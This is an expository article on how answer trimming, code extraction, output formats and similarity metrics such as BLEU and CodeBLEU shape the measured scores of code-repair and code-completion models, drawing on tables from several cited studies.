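They also regraded the same answers without any trimming. All the systems in the study start from one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of its weights, while a LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that researchers train with the original model frozen. Code2LoRA uses a second network to generate an adapter for each repository from that repository's code. These are the scores on 6,414 assertions from repositories that the systems had not seen in training:

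| System | Trimmed exact match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7% | 44.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.4% | 14.8% |
| One LoRA adapter for all repositories | 47.4% | 7.5% |
| Code2LoRA | 63.8% | 63.8% |

Full fine-tuning improves the original model by 5.7 points with trimming but makes it 29.6 points worse without trimming. The fine-tuned model had learned what the value should be but kept writing after it. Hotsko and colleagues say that the ranking is the same under both metrics, but the original model is last with trimming and second without it. Their main claim still holds, since Code2LoRA is first either way and its lead is larger without trimming.

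*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) studies fill-in-the-middle completion, where a model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. The paper reports every exact-match result twice, once on the full output and once after first-N-lines truncation. The grader truncates by keeping only the first N lines of the output, where N is the number of lines in the reference.

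Their main benchmark, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps where models tend to invent a method, parameter, variable or import. On it, truncation raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 45.7% to 52.0% at 3 billion parameters and from 42.8% to 48.8% at 7 billion. After the models were fine-tuned on completions that end exactly where the gap ends, truncation added only 0.7 and 0.4 points. In the Code2LoRA result, by contrast, the fine-tuned models were the ones that kept writing past the end of the answer, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't always teach a model to stop.

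The effect varies a lot between model families. The next table compares three 7-billion-parameter models on Delulu and on a task from another benchmark, SAFIM, where the missing part is a block of code. (The Qwen figures on Delulu differ slightly from those above, which average two runs.)

| Model | Delulu, full output | Delulu, first N lines | SAFIM blocks, full output | SAFIM blocks, first N lines |
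|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 42.9% | 48.8% | 12.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, fine-tuned | 61.7% | 61.8% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| StarCoder2 | 43.9% | 48.2% | 26.1% | 32.7% |
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 59.3% | 59.6% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| CodeLlama | 23.6% | 46.2% | 7.2% | 28.8% |
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 58.8% | 18.3% | 19.4% |

Fine-tuning raises CodeLlama's Delulu score by 35.1 points when the full output is graded but by only 12.6 when the output is truncated first, so most of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to stop generating.

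On the SAFIM blocks, fine-tuning helps all three models on the full output, but after truncation all three do better without it. Erfanian and colleagues write that the fine-tuned models still do better in every case after truncation, which these figures contradict. One likely reason for the reversal is that the fine-tuning examples were short, usually a single logical line, so the fine-tuned models may stop too early on a longer block, and truncation can't supply the missing lines.

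Trimming occasionally lowers a model's score. One 3-billion-parameter model dropped from 47.2% to 39.4% on gaps of random length. Some correct answers may have begun with a blank line, which the comparison ignores but trimming counts as one of the N lines to keep, so the last line of code was cut.

EM-trim searches the whole answer, so a model can pass by listing several candidates or by mentioning the right line after a wrong one. Rules that keep only the start of an answer prevent this, but they would be a poor choice for grading a chat model's repairs. Answer A has the correct loop header in the middle of a paragraph, so a grader that kept only the first line would reject it.

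### Cleaning the answer with the reference

Guo and colleagues defend EM-trim by arguing that a contributor could easily remove the extra text. This is reasonable when the extra text is an explanation around a code block, since a programmer can tell English from C without knowing the right answer. It is less convincing when the extra text is also code. First-N-lines truncation keeps only as many lines as the reference has, and a programmer looking at twelve plausible lines doesn't know that the reference has three.

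*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks rather than code, uses a similar cut. The researchers found the earliest point in each correct response at which their extractor would already return the right answer, and calculated how much a model could save by stopping there. They call this an upper bound and "not an implementable stopping rule", because it needs the correct answer. Erfanian and colleagues likewise describe their truncated scores as what a model could gain from a perfect guide to length. The unmodified models' wins on the SAFIM blocks therefore show what those models could do with such a guide, which nobody using them would have.

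*Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists four benchmarks that trim completions as part of normal grading. Two keep only as many lines as the reference has. A third, SAFIM, stops once the output contains the kind of program structure found in the reference, and the fourth stops at the first complete statement. When Ding and colleagues turned off trimming on SAFIM, the average share of completions that passed the tests fell by 1.8 to 5.2 points across four models. They say that trimming creates an "illusion of competence".

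Trimming can also make a competent model look worse. Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, give an example where the reference is one line, `for i in str(abs(num)):`. Their fine-tuned model wrote five lines that strip the minus sign from the number and then loop over its digits. The completed function works, but if a grader keeps only the first line, `if num < 0:`, the function breaks. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024), which introduced SAFIM, gives the same reason for not keeping only the first line.

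This cut does no harm under exact match, because the five-line version could never equal the reference, but under tests it turns a pass into a failure. Ahmad and colleagues used tests to measure the effect on Qwen2.5-Coder before and after fine-tuning. For the first two kinds of gap, the grader cuts the output to the reference's line count. For random spans, which can start or end mid-line, it removes only text that repeats the surrounding code.

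| Model | One line, untrimmed | One line, trimmed | Several lines, untrimmed | Several lines, trimmed | Random span, untrimmed | Random span, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47.1% | 53.3% | 22.4% | 24.3% | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 91.6% | 88.7% | 67.4% | 61.0% | 34.2% | 43.0% |
| 32B | 74.7% | 77.0% | 47.7% | 56.9% | 5.9% | 22.7% |
| 32B, fine-tuned | 94.8% | 91.4% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 37.6% | 48.0% |

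Cutting a model's output to the length of the reference fix raises the original models' scores and lowers the fine-tuned models' scores, so it understates the benefit of fine-tuning. Removing repeated context raises the scores of all the models.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend the second method, which also has the advantage of not using the reference. The grader deletes the longest stretch at the start of the completion that repeats the end of the preceding code, and the longest stretch at the end of the completion that repeats the start of the following code. An editor could do this for a real user.

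The published code can break a correct completion because it deletes any overlap between the end of the completion and the code after the gap, even a single character. Suppose the finished line should be `f(g(x))`, the gap covers `f(g(x)`, and the code after the gap starts with the last bracket. A correct completion also ends in a bracket, so the grader deletes that bracket and the finished line becomes `f(g(x)`, which doesn't compile. Requiring a longer overlap, such as a whole line, would prevent this but miss some genuine repeats.

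Whether to trim an answer depends on how it will be used. Someone who copies code out of a chat reply loses little if the model adds a paragraph, so plain exact match would understate how useful the reply is. Extracting the code block without consulting the reference is closer to what that person does. An autocomplete tool or an automatic repair system inserts the output straight into a file, where one extra line can stop the program from compiling. The untrimmed score is the relevant one for these tools, and a trimmed score next to it helps show whether the model missed the fix or produced it and then kept writing.

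Ding and colleagues tested models that had to fill a gap in the code and end the patch themselves. They used 313 Java bugs from Defects4J, each of which a developer could fix by replacing or adding one continuous chunk, and checked the patches with the project's tests. They trained each of four models once normally and once with an added task, which was to predict the share of the missing section still to write. At position t in a section of M tokens, that share is (M − t)/M. The added task raised the number of bugs with a test-passing patch from 33 to 39, from 58 to 59, from 39 to 41 and from 41 to 47. These gains are small and some may be due to chance. They may also come from better planning of the code as well as better stopping. But a grader that trimmed every patch to the reference's length could have hidden part of the improvement.

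## Extracting runnable code from a mixed answer

Formatting still matters when a grader runs tests on the repaired program instead of comparing text, because a compiler reads the whole file. If a model returns the corrected array function under the sentence "Here is the corrected function", the C compiler tries to parse the sentence as code and stops with an error. Markdown fences, the lines of three backticks that chat models put above and below a block of code, have the same effect. The grader then records a failed repair even though the function is correct.

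A grader that runs code therefore has to extract it first. Unlike EM-trim, the usual extraction methods don't use the reference, so a tool for programmers could use them too. Much of the evidence about them comes from code translation, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language. As in repair, the grader extracts the code from the answer, compiles it and runs it on test inputs.

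### Running the answer unchanged

Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format*, tested eleven open models on 3,820 translations between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. They measured computational accuracy, the share of translations that run and produce the expected output. (Each program had only one test, so some of the accepted translations may be wrong.)

The basic prompt included an instruction to respond with only the output code, but 59.3% of sampled answers contained extra text. An older prompt without that instruction led to extra text in only 32.7% of answers, perhaps because it ended with the target language's name and the word "Code:", which made code the natural continuation.

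When Macedo and colleagues ran the answers to the basic prompt unchanged, average accuracy was 4.92%. They then applied a regular expression, a search pattern that pulled out the text between two fences, and the average rose to 20.98%. Finally they added an opening fence to the end of the prompt, so that the model only had to write the code and close the block. With the same regular expression, the average was 31.92%. (The paper also gives this average as 35.74%, but that figure is the share of programs that compiled under the basic prompt with the regular expression.)

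The rise from 4.92% to 20.98% comes entirely from the grading, because the models' answers were the same. The further rise to 31.92% is harder to interpret because the new prompt also changed the answers.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Basic prompt, answer unchanged | Basic prompt, regular expression | Prompt with opening fence, regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|
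| CodeLlama 7B | 18.30% | 1.83% | 33.27% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.51% | 0% | 38.12% |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0% | 43.12% | 43.30% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.28% | 35.60% | 0% |
| WizardCoder Python 34B | 0% | 15.42% | 43.85% |
| Average of all eleven | 4.92% | 20.98% | 31.92% |

A different model scores highest in each column. WizardCoder Python 34B has the best score in the last column but no correct translations in the first. Macedo and colleagues read 350 of its raw answers and found extra text or code fences in every one.

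Using an extractor can be worse than running the answer unchanged, as it was for CodeLlama. The 13-billion-parameter version rarely used fences under the basic prompt, so the regular expression found a match in only 0.68% of its answers and the extractor discarded the rest. A simple remedy is to run the whole answer whenever the expression finds no match. Answers that compile unchanged almost never contain fences, so extraction and running the whole answer succeed on different answers, and their scores roughly add up. With this fallback, the average score under the basic prompt would have been about 26% rather than 21%.

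Mixtral failed in the opposite way, by opening a second fence before its code when the prompt had already opened one. The regular expression took the text between the two fences, which was English. It found a match in 60.4% of Mixtral's answers, but none of the resulting programs compiled. A high match rate therefore doesn't show that extraction worked. When Macedo and colleagues checked 440 answers from all the models by hand, the regular expression had matched 95.45% of them but had extracted code from only 92.73%.

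### Choosing between several blocks

Taking the text between two fences works well if the answer has one block, but chat models often write several. An answer might quote the faulty array function in one block, give the corrected function in the next, and end with a short block that shows how to call it. A grader that takes the first block gets the faulty function, and one that takes the last block gets only the example call. Taking the longest block also selects the faulty function here, because its `i <= N` is one character longer than the corrected `i < N`.

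Joining the code blocks into one file works in some languages. Python allows a program to define a function twice and uses the later definition, so the corrected version would replace the faulty one. C doesn't allow a second definition, so the joined file wouldn't compile. For repair, it might be better to take the last block that defines the function and differs from the original code. This rule would still pick the wrong block if the model gave a good fix and then a worse alternative.

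When a grader removes the code fences, it also has to remove the language name that usually follows the opening backticks. If it deletes only the backticks, the name stays on a line of its own. In Python, a line containing just `python` is valid syntax because it could refer to a variable. The program therefore compiles, then crashes because no such variable exists, and the grader records a formatting mistake as a runtime error.

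### Finding code without fences

Some answers have no fences, and others have a closing fence without an opening one. The grader then has to tell code from English.

A grader can delete lines that begin with known phrases such as "Here is the". This rule is easy to write and check, but the list only covers phrases its developers have seen. A new model that introduces its code differently ("Sure! The bug was in the loop") would score badly until somebody extended the list.

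A more general method is to use a parser. The grader tries every run of consecutive lines and keeps the longest one that parses as a program. An answer of 100 lines has 5,050 such runs, which a computer can check quickly. The method can mistake short pieces of English for code, because a line that says only `Done` parses in Python as a variable name. It also can't tell a quoted faulty function from a corrected one, since both parse. It finds nothing in answer A, which has the corrected loop header inside a paragraph, because a loop header without a body isn't a complete statement in C.

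The parser method can also be too lenient. If a model's answer ends with half a line of stray code, the grader drops that line and the rest may pass the tests, but a user who pasted the whole answer into a file would get an error.

When code fences are missing or don't pair up, *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl et al., 2026) finds the code by scoring each line on whether it looks like code or prose. A line gains a point for each programming keyword and each operator, and further points for features such as indentation, brackets, a final semicolon, or names in camelCase or snake_case. It loses 2 points for each piece of inline code in backticks, 5 if it starts with a bullet or list number, and 20 if it opens with a phrase typical of explanations.

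The corrected loop header, indented inside its function, would score 7. It gets one point for the indentation, one for the brackets, two for the keywords `for` and `int`, and three for the operators `=`, `<` and `++`. But consider this sentence:

> The loop is safe for empty arrays and will not return early if N is 1.

It also scores 7, because "is" (twice), "for", "and", "not", "return" and "if" are all keywords in Python. The scores alone can't separate it from the code unless its opening is on the list of typical phrases.

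Real code can also score too low. Programmers sometimes split a long calculation so that a line begins with a minus sign, as in `- discount)`. The line loses 5 points because the minus sign looks like a bullet, and gains only 3 for its indentation, bracket and operator. If the grader removed the line as prose, it would break a correct program.

### Four extraction rules on the same answers

Kowalczuk and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones, using the same answers from eight open models. The models translated programs from Go, Java and Python into five languages. The table gives the share of translations that passed their tests.

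| Model | Fences removed | Fences and known phrases removed | Code must follow the prompt's opening fence | Line scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68% | 53.30% | 53.57% | 56.29% |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43% | 26.02% | 25.25% | 27.53% |
| Mixtral | 15.61% | 21.52% | 5.40% | 23.14% |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 21.25% | 21.25% | 21.25% | 22.71% |
| Llama 3 | 11.25% | 17.41% | 0.00% | 17.91% |
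| Phi-3 | 8.86% | 8.86% | 0.00% | 9.75% |
| Mistral | 4.13% | 7.52% | 0.16% | 8.51% |
| Dolphin-Phi-2 | 1.93% | 2.76% | 2.98% | 3.77% |

Codestral scores slightly below Dolphin-Mixtral when the grader removes only the fences, but almost 29 points above it with line scoring. Codestral is the only model in the group trained mainly for code, and a reader who saw only the fence-removal scores would conclude that this training hardly helped.

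Llama 3's score falls from 17.91% to zero under the rule that expects code immediately after the prompt's opening fence. The model tended to begin with a remark instead, and something similar happened to Mixtral in the experiment by Macedo and colleagues. Both research groups opened the fence in the prompt, which wiped out the scores of models that didn't start with code.

Line scoring gives the highest score for every model. This is less likely to be a result of lenient grading than it would be with a text comparison, because English prose or half a program will almost never pass the tests. Most extraction errors therefore turn correct answers into failures.

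However, the extra complexity of line scoring brings little improvement. Line scoring raises the average by 7.3 points over removing only the fences, but removing known phrases already raises it by 5.9. Codestral alone accounts for more than half of the 7.3 points, and the average gain for the other seven models is 3.7 points.

The extractor also makes a small fix to the model's Java code, renaming the main class to match the file name because the compiler requires this. That seems reasonable in a benchmark that doesn't give the model the file name, but it would be less reasonable if the prompt had specified one.

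Even with line scoring, 69.1% of Mistral's translations failed to compile, compared with 13.9% of Codestral's. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to the models' limited ability to write correct syntax in the target language. Differences between target languages support this explanation. About 72% of Dolphin-Mixtral's translations into Go failed to compile, compared with only about 15% of those into Java. Leftover English prose, another possible cause, should have affected both languages about equally.

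In the same study, five models got one chance to repair their failed translations, and Codestral's success rate rose from 56.29% to 70.33%. Extraction mistakes can interfere with this kind of repair when the grader sends errors back to the model. If the extractor leaves a sentence of English in the file, the compiler's message will be about that sentence, and the model then has to fix a problem that wasn't in its code.

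Both translation studies used small open models, some from 2023, that are far behind the current frontier. Kowalczuk and colleagues also compressed the weights to about 5.5 bits each. The results show how badly an extractor can distort a model's score, but not how often a current model would trigger the same failures.

### Code inside JSON

Some prompts ask for the answer in JSON, a data format that should make the code easy to extract because it's in a named field. JSON doesn't allow real line breaks inside a piece of text, so the model has to write each one as a backslash followed by the letter n. The grader's JSON reader then turns it back into a line break.

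Models that return code in a JSON string sometimes escape line breaks with two backslashes instead of one. The JSON parser then produces the two characters `\n` instead of a line break, so the whole program ends up on one line. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports that this mistake brings pass rates close to zero unless the grader corrects it.

Replacing every `\n` with a line break would create new errors. In Python, `print("one\ntwo")` is correct, but putting a real line break between those quotation marks causes a syntax error. A safer grader first tries to parse the program unchanged, and decodes the text a second time only if parsing fails.

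The same study tested OpenAI models on 164 Python problems that required writing new code, not repairing it. It asked for answers as plain code, JSON or XML, which marks the code with named tags. GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.1% with plain code, 75.4% with JSON and 82.0% with XML. GPT-4.1, a larger and newer model, averaged 89.2%, 88.2% and 89.1%. So format made little difference to GPT-4.1, at least with an extractor that had several fallback methods. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is no longer a frontier model either.

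The reasoning model o3-mini, by contrast, passed only 59.8% of the problems when the prompt had no special instructions, but 88.6% when the prompt asked for JSON. The paper suggests that a fixed format complements the model's hidden reasoning, but extraction could also explain the difference. Prompts that left the format open but gave o3-mini a role or told it that the task was urgent also scored at least 77%. A sentence about urgency seems more likely to change how the model lays out its answer than to improve its programming by 17 points. Since the researchers logged the extraction method for each answer, they could check whether the plain prompt produced more answers that the extractor couldn't handle.

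### A fence that reversed a repair result

Code fences also changed the outcome of a program-repair experiment by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*. They studied diffusion language models, which can revise words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. To create bugs, they replaced one token in each correct Python program with another of the same kind, such as `<` with `>=`, and kept only the altered programs that failed their tests.

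They compared three versions of the model LLaDA-8B on 3,184 of these programs: the original, one with ordinary fine-tuning on code, and one with fine-tuning that also taught it to recognise wrong tokens. The table shows the share of programs repaired after one and four rounds of revision, averaged over four datasets and three types of bug.

| Version | One round, output unchanged | One round, cut at first fence | Four rounds, output unchanged | Four rounds, cut at first fence |
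|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.1% | 55.1% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5% | 60.0% | 46.0% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong tokens | 53.0% | 72.5% | 51.8% | 62.3% |

The original model scores best when the grader runs the output unchanged, which makes fine-tuning seem harmful, but it scores worst when the grader cuts the output at the first code fence before running it.

The fine-tuned models had learned to write fences from their training data, whereas the original model never wrote one. Most of the trouble came from HumanEval+, whose programs began with a blank line and ended with two line breaks. The models could edit this empty space, and they put fences in it. After one round, 94.9% of the HumanEval+ programs from the model trained on wrong tokens contained a fence, compared with at most 8.9% on each of the other three datasets.

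Cutting at the first fence works if the fence comes after the code, as it usually did after one round. After four rounds, the model trained on wrong tokens also put a fence in the opening blank line of 221 of the 511 HumanEval+ programs. The grader cut everything after that fence and tested an empty program, which failed.

Zhang and colleagues therefore regraded the output with a rule that deletes the fences and keeps the code on both sides. The model's score after four rounds rose from 62.3% to 70.7%, and its lead over the original model grew from 2.8 points to 11.2. Because they wrote this rule after finding the problem, they used it only for diagnosis and kept the lower score as their main result. It is also worth copying their check on the original rule, in which they counted the fences in each model's output and confirmed that the rule removed no code from the original model's programs.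 This makes it much harder to argue that they chose the rule to favour fine-tuning.

### Whole programs and patches

If a repair model returns a patch instead of a whole program, the grader has to apply the patch before it can run anything, and a patch with the right idea can fail at this step too.

A diff usually includes line numbers and some unchanged lines around the edit, so the patch may not apply if the model gets either wrong. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) compared diffs with complete programs on BugSourceBench, a set of repair tasks with bugs introduced by people, by language models, and by people editing a model's code. Diffs often did worse. They attribute this to fragile formatting and problems applying the patches, and they used complete programs in their main experiments.

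In a search-and-replace block, the model quotes the code to change and gives the new code, and a program makes the swap without needing line numbers. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) compared these blocks with whole-file output on C++ solutions to 20 competition problems. They repeatedly asked each model to look for bugs, without showing it any tests. If a block was invalid, for example because the quoted code wasn't in the file, they left the program unchanged.

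In runs without random sampling that began with a wrong solution, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turned a wrong program into a correct one in 10.1% of steps when it wrote whole files and 2.3% when it wrote blocks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.9% and 0.4%. The format can't explain the whole gap, because the prompt for blocks asked the model to fix only the most important bug. A program with two separate bugs could become correct in one step with whole-file output, but would normally need two steps with blocks.

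Treating an invalid block as no change also lowers both the repair rate and the rate at which a model breaks working code. A wrong program stays wrong, so the step counts as a failed repair, while a program that is already correct is protected from a harmful edit. Even with this protection, among solutions that started out correct, Gemini broke a working program in 29.3% of steps with blocks, compared with 16.5% with whole files.

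### Should a format failure count against the model?

As with trimming, this depends partly on whether a tool will insert the output straight into a file or a programmer will copy the code out of a chat reply. The grader may also cause a format failure. Mixtral scored 35.60% with one prompt but zero with another, because the regular expression didn't match its answers to the second prompt. Anyone who wanted to use Mixtral would notice this almost at once and write a different pattern. The zero is accurate for that combination of model, prompt and pattern, but it is almost no evidence of how well Mixtral translates code.

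A benchmark can report extraction failures separately by giving the share of answers from which it extracted code, along with the share of all answers that passed the tests. Readers who need clean output can use both figures, and readers who would extract the code themselves can see how much the pass rate might understate the model's ability to fix code.

Counting only the answers with extracted code can also mislead. With the basic prompt and the regular expression, WizardCoder Python 34B translated 15.42% of the programs correctly and Magicoder-S-CL 43.12%. The regular expression matched only 28.48% of WizardCoder's answers but 99.35% of Magicoder's. Among the matched answers, WizardCoder's pass rate was 54% and Magicoder's 43%, which makes WizardCoder look much better. With the prompt that opened the code fence, the regular expression matched at least 99% of both models' answers, and their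 scores were 43.85% and 43.30%. The models were about equally good, and the answers that WizardCoder had fenced under the basic prompt were probably on easier tasks.

Forcing every model to produce clean output would make extraction unnecessary. Some software can restrict a model's choice of words so that the output always follows a given grammar, and Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest testing this for code. It might also change the quality of the code, since GPT-4o-mini scored differently with JSON and XML. A more modest precaution is to keep the raw answers, so that researchers can regrade them with a second extractor without running the model again. If the ranking changes, they should read some failed answers before drawing conclusions about the models.

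## Scoring similarity to the reference fix

Many repair datasets contain only fragments of code and no tests, so a grader can't run the answers. Exact match works on fragments, but it gives zero both to an answer that is one token off and to nonsense. A similarity score gives partial credit based on how closely an answer resembles the reference, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

### How the scores work

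The most common score, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. (A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it.) The score is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where b penalises short answers. It equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if the reference has r tokens and the answer has only c.

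Take answer B from the array example, which correctly changes the loop condition to `i <= N - 1`. Its loop header has 16 tokens and the reference has 14. Of the 16 tokens, 13 occur in the reference, the exceptions being `<=`, `-` and `1`. The line also shares 10 of its 15 pairs, 8 of its 14 triples and 6 of its 13 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 1/7 and its fourth root is 0.615, so a fully correct fix gets a BLEU score of 61.5. (Researchers often add up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, so a published BLEU score is not always an average over answers.)

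Edit similarity takes the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, divides it by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. Answer B's header has 22 characters, not counting spaces, and deleting three of them gives the reference, so its edit similarity is 1 − 3/22, or 86%.

An AST match compares syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure but not its layout, and gives only a yes or no. Answer B fails because its condition contains a subtraction and the reference's does not.

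CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four parts, usually with equal weights:

- ordinary BLEU
- a version of BLEU that gives extra weight to keywords such as `for` and `return`
- syntax match, the share of subtrees (pieces of the syntax tree) that the two programs have in common
- dataflow match, the share of the reference's dataflow links that the answer also has, where a link records which variables a value comes from

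The syntax and dataflow parts of CodeBLEU do little to help it detect the array bug, although they should make it more sensitive to a program's logic. Changing `<` to `<=` doesn't change where any variable gets its value, so the buggy function's dataflow matches the reference perfectly. If the syntax part compares kinds of expression and ignores the operators, the buggy function gets a perfect syntax score too.

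### Copying the bug

In translation, a system that returns its input unchanged will normally score close to zero, because the input is in the wrong language. In repair, the input is already almost the right answer. The faulty loop header differs from the reference in one token, and its BLEU score is 78.3, well above the 61.5 for answer B. The order is the same when the grader compares whole functions:

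| Function returned | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original bug, unchanged | no | 93.7 |
| B: `i <= N - 1` | yes | 87.5 |
| E: rewrite with a `while` loop | yes | 58.3 |
| D: right only on the tested arrays | no | 22.6 |

The unchanged bug scores higher in the longer text because more of the text is the same. Suppose that a program has n tokens and the fix replaces one of them, away from either end, and that the wrong token appears nowhere in the reference. The unchanged program then scores

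BLEU = ((n − 5)(n − 7) / (n(n − 2)))^(1/4).

The similarity score is 78.3 for the 14 tokens of the loop header and 93.7 for the 42 tokens of the function. It approaches 100 as the program gets longer, even though the bug remains.

In *FixEval*, Haque, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on real bugs. They took competitive programming solutions that an online judge had rejected and paired each with the same user's later accepted solution. They fine-tuned two early code models, PLBART and CodeT5, and added a baseline that copies the buggy program. The models in this table also received the judge's verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "runtime error".

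| Language and system | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Exact match | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, copy of the bug | 80.28 | 75.43 | 0% | 0% |
| Java, PLBART | 59.84 | 58.62 | 1.46% | 8.43% |
| Java, CodeT5 | 62.54 | 63.71 | 2.45% | 10.94% |
| Python, copy of the bug | 68.55 | 68.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Python, PLBART | 62.25 | 62.21 | 2.46% | 7.01% |
| Python, CodeT5 | 64.67 | 63.28 | 2.97% | 7.32% |

The copy fixes nothing but beats both models on BLEU and CodeBLEU in both languages. It also has the best syntax match and dataflow match. The Java programs have 331 tokens on average, and the formula gives 99.2 for that length. The actual score is 80.28, presumably because most of these fixes change much more than one token.

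BLEU and CodeBLEU rank CodeT5 above PLBART, as the tests do. They are less helpful for showing whether the verdict is useful to a model. For CodeT5 on Java, adding the verdict raised pass@1 from 8.65% to 10.94%, but BLEU rose by only 0.23 and exact match fell from 2.96% to 2.45%. However, pass@1 and the text scores come from different samples. Haque and colleagues ran tests on two programs per problem, at most 558 programs in Java, while the text scores cover about 43,000. With so few programs tested, the 2.3-point rise in pass@1 could be luck.

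The copying problem remains if the grader runs tests but gives partial credit. The unchanged Java programs passed 37.95% of their test cases on average, and CodeT5's first answers passed 44.99%. In Python the figures were 41.55% and 48.75%. A rejected program often handles most ordinary inputs and fails on a few unusual ones, so a system that returns it unchanged still gets a good part of the credit.

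In *RunBugRun*, Prenner and Robbes (2023) cite the copying result as a reason to use datasets with tests. Their dataset has about 450,000 pairs of buggy and fixed programs in eight languages. They kept only pairs that differ by fewer than six tokens, so copying would probably score even higher on BLEU there than in *FixEval*.

They also give an example of the opposite error. A fix calls for `x / 2`, and the model writes `x * 0.5`. In Python the two expressions give the same result for ordinary numbers, but they share only the token `x`. With no matching pair of tokens, BLEU for the expression alone is zero. (The choice of language matters here. In C, if `x` is the integer 3, the first expression gives 1 and the second gives 1.5.)

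### Different measures, different winners

The same bias can affect a comparison between real models, where it is harder to spot than in a baseline that copies its input. In *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering*, Paul, Hossain and colleagues (2023) gave four models, none of them close to the current frontier, faulty Java code and a reviewer's comment. They fine-tuned PLBART and CodeT5, and prompted two OpenAI models without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Code-DaVinci-Edit, the second of which edits code according to an instruction.

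They used two datasets, one by Tufano and colleagues and one called Review4Repair, with 1,719 and 2,955 test samples. Two developers also read 314 and 340 of each model's answers and judged whether the new code did what the reviewer had asked. The approval figures below average the two developers' judgments. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores are for prompts without examples, after its answers were cleaned up.

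| Model | Tufano, BLEU | Tufano, exact match | Tufano, approval | Review4Repair, BLEU | Review4Repair, exact match | Review4Repair, approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLBART | 87.55 | 32.98% | 52.1% | 40.97 | 25.28% | 40.9% |
| CodeT5 | 86.96 | 33.28% | 52.9% | 45.98 | 29.82% | 50.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.95 | 31.70% | 55.6% | 76.38 | 22.06% | 38.7% |
| Code-DaVinci-Edit | 85.10 | 40.70% | 56.9% | 75.29 | 25.05% | 43.7% |

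On the Tufano dataset, PLBART has the highest BLEU, but Code-DaVinci-Edit exactly reproduced the developer's code for about 130 more samples. An exact match scores 100 on BLEU, so PLBART's lead must come from its inexact answers. If BLEU were a simple average over answers, PLBART's inexact answers would average about 81 and Code-DaVinci-Edit's about 75. PLBART may have changed less code in these answers, which raises BLEU.

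The disagreement is larger on Review4Repair. CodeT5 has the most exact matches and the highest approval. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranks last on both measures, yet its BLEU score is 30 points higher than CodeT5's. The length of the compared text could explain much of this. Paul and colleagues trained PLBART and CodeT5 to return only the replacement for a marked chunk, but they gave the prompted models all the code and asked them to refactor it. If the comparison for the prompted models included unchanged code, that code would raise their scores, as it does for a copy of the bug.

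In both datasets, the model with the highest BLEU has the lowest approval of the four. This means little on the Tufano dataset, where less than 5 points separate the highest approval from the lowest. CodeBLEU does better on that dataset and ranks the four models in the same order as exact match. On Review4Repair, CodeBLEU ranks CodeT5 third.

BLEU is also much less sensitive than exact match to text around the code. Paul and colleagues removed explanations, headings and formatting marks from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. On Review4Repair, this raised exact match from 6.90% to 22.06%, but BLEU only from 75.42 to 76.38. A few extra words next to a long piece of code hardly change the share of matching n-grams. BLEU is therefore a reasonable choice when code can't be reliably extracted from the answers, but for the same reason it is poor at detecting a small mistake in the code.

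### Removing the shared text

BLEU-trim cuts away text around the presumed fix but leaves the unchanged code inside it. *Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) removes that code as well. It finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order, with gaps allowed, in the original program, the reference and the answer, and deletes it from all three. The remaining tokens mark where at least one version differs.

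The score then compares these remains with SARI, a measure from research on simplifying text:

SARI = (F_add + F_keep + P_del) / 3.

F_add is high if the answer adds the same n-grams as the reference, and F_keep is high if both keep the same n-grams from the original. P_del is the share of the answer's deletions that the reference also makes. SARI alone can give a copy of the original up to a third of the full score, because the copy keeps everything that the reference keeps. Removing the shared code reduces the copy's score to zero.

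A simpler method uses BLEU to compare two lists of changes, one from the original to the reference and one from the original to the answer. The score can be misleadingly high when the reference and the answer both replace the same long block, but with different code, because the matching deletions can outweigh the mismatch in the new code.

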